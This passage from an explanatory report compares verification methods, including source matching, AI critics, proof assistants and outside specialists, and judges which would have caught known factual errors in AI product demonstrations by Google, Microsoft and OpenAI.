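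None of these studies measured how many errors a specialist would find in a product launch. A vendor can consult a specialist and still keep the product secret. Google could have sent an astronomer the sentence about the telescope without revealing anything about Bard, and OpenAI had outside developers sign confidentiality agreements before they tried GPT-5.

### Checks that software can do

Software that draws a chart directly from a table of results gives every bar the right height, unless someone changes the chart afterward. It would have prevented the mismatched bars in the GPT-5 presentation with almost no extra work per chart, but it would not have corrected the slide that, according to Altman, had the wrong numbers.

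Matching figures to a source document works in a similar way, but the software must compare more than the digits, because Bing's gross margin for Gap was a real figure with the wrong label. A useful check would store the number with its label, period and basis, such as "gross margin, third quarter of 2022, adjusted: 38.7 percent," so that Bing's figure would fail to match. Someone would have to enter or confirm those details once for each source, which might take longer than checking a single short answer by hand. This makes more sense for long tables like those in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post.

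AI critics also catch more errors when they can use software. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, with the same model and instructions, the ability to run code raised the share of numerical errors caught in astrophysics papers from 79 to 91 percent. Mathematical objections were less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

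Mathematicians can use a stricter check, a proof assistant such as Lean. They write both a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. An argument with a gap fails this check, even if it might have convinced many readers.

A proof checker such as Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its standard subtraction on them makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never less than zero for any natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof is sound, but the same claim about ordinary subtraction is false. A person who knows the subject still has to read the theorem and its definitions, although these are often much shorter than the proof.

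Factual claims have the same weakness. A program could easily find the earliest entry in a list of planet photographs, but if the list began in 2022, the program would wrongly credit the Webb telescope with the first one.

### Matching the checks to the known errors

Nobody has tried these checks on the vendors' original drafts, so the matches below are judgments based on what each error required a reviewer to notice. Google and Microsoft could not have used critics as good as those tested in 2026 when they prepared their 2023 demonstrations.

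| Check | Would probably have caught | Could easily have missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic that must look up each claim | Bard's telescope; Bing's figures for Gap and Lululemon; SearchGPT's festival dates | The Gouda statistic, if it trusted repeated web pages; the GPT-5 bars |
| Evidence shown beside each claim | Bing's financial figures and vacuum drawbacks; SearchGPT's dates | Bard's telescope, if the evidence was NASA's ambiguous announcement |
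| Reviewer's own answer written first | The AI Pin's eclipse and almonds; Copilot's text-size advice | Bard's telescope; Bing's Mexico City bars |
| Outside specialist | Bard's telescope; Gemini's film-camera advice; the Gouda statistic | Bing's financial figures, unless the specialist opened the reports |
| Chart drawn from data | The GPT-5 bars | The GPT-5 slide with wrong numbers |
| Automatic match with a source, including labels | Bing's financial figures | The Gouda statistic, if the source contained it |

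The table omits planted errors and rotation because both keep reviewers alert, and a more alert reviewer could have caught any error they were able to recognize. The Gouda statistic is the hardest case for automated checks, but a critic could still have caught it if it had been told to find who measured the figure and to reject any page that only repeated it.
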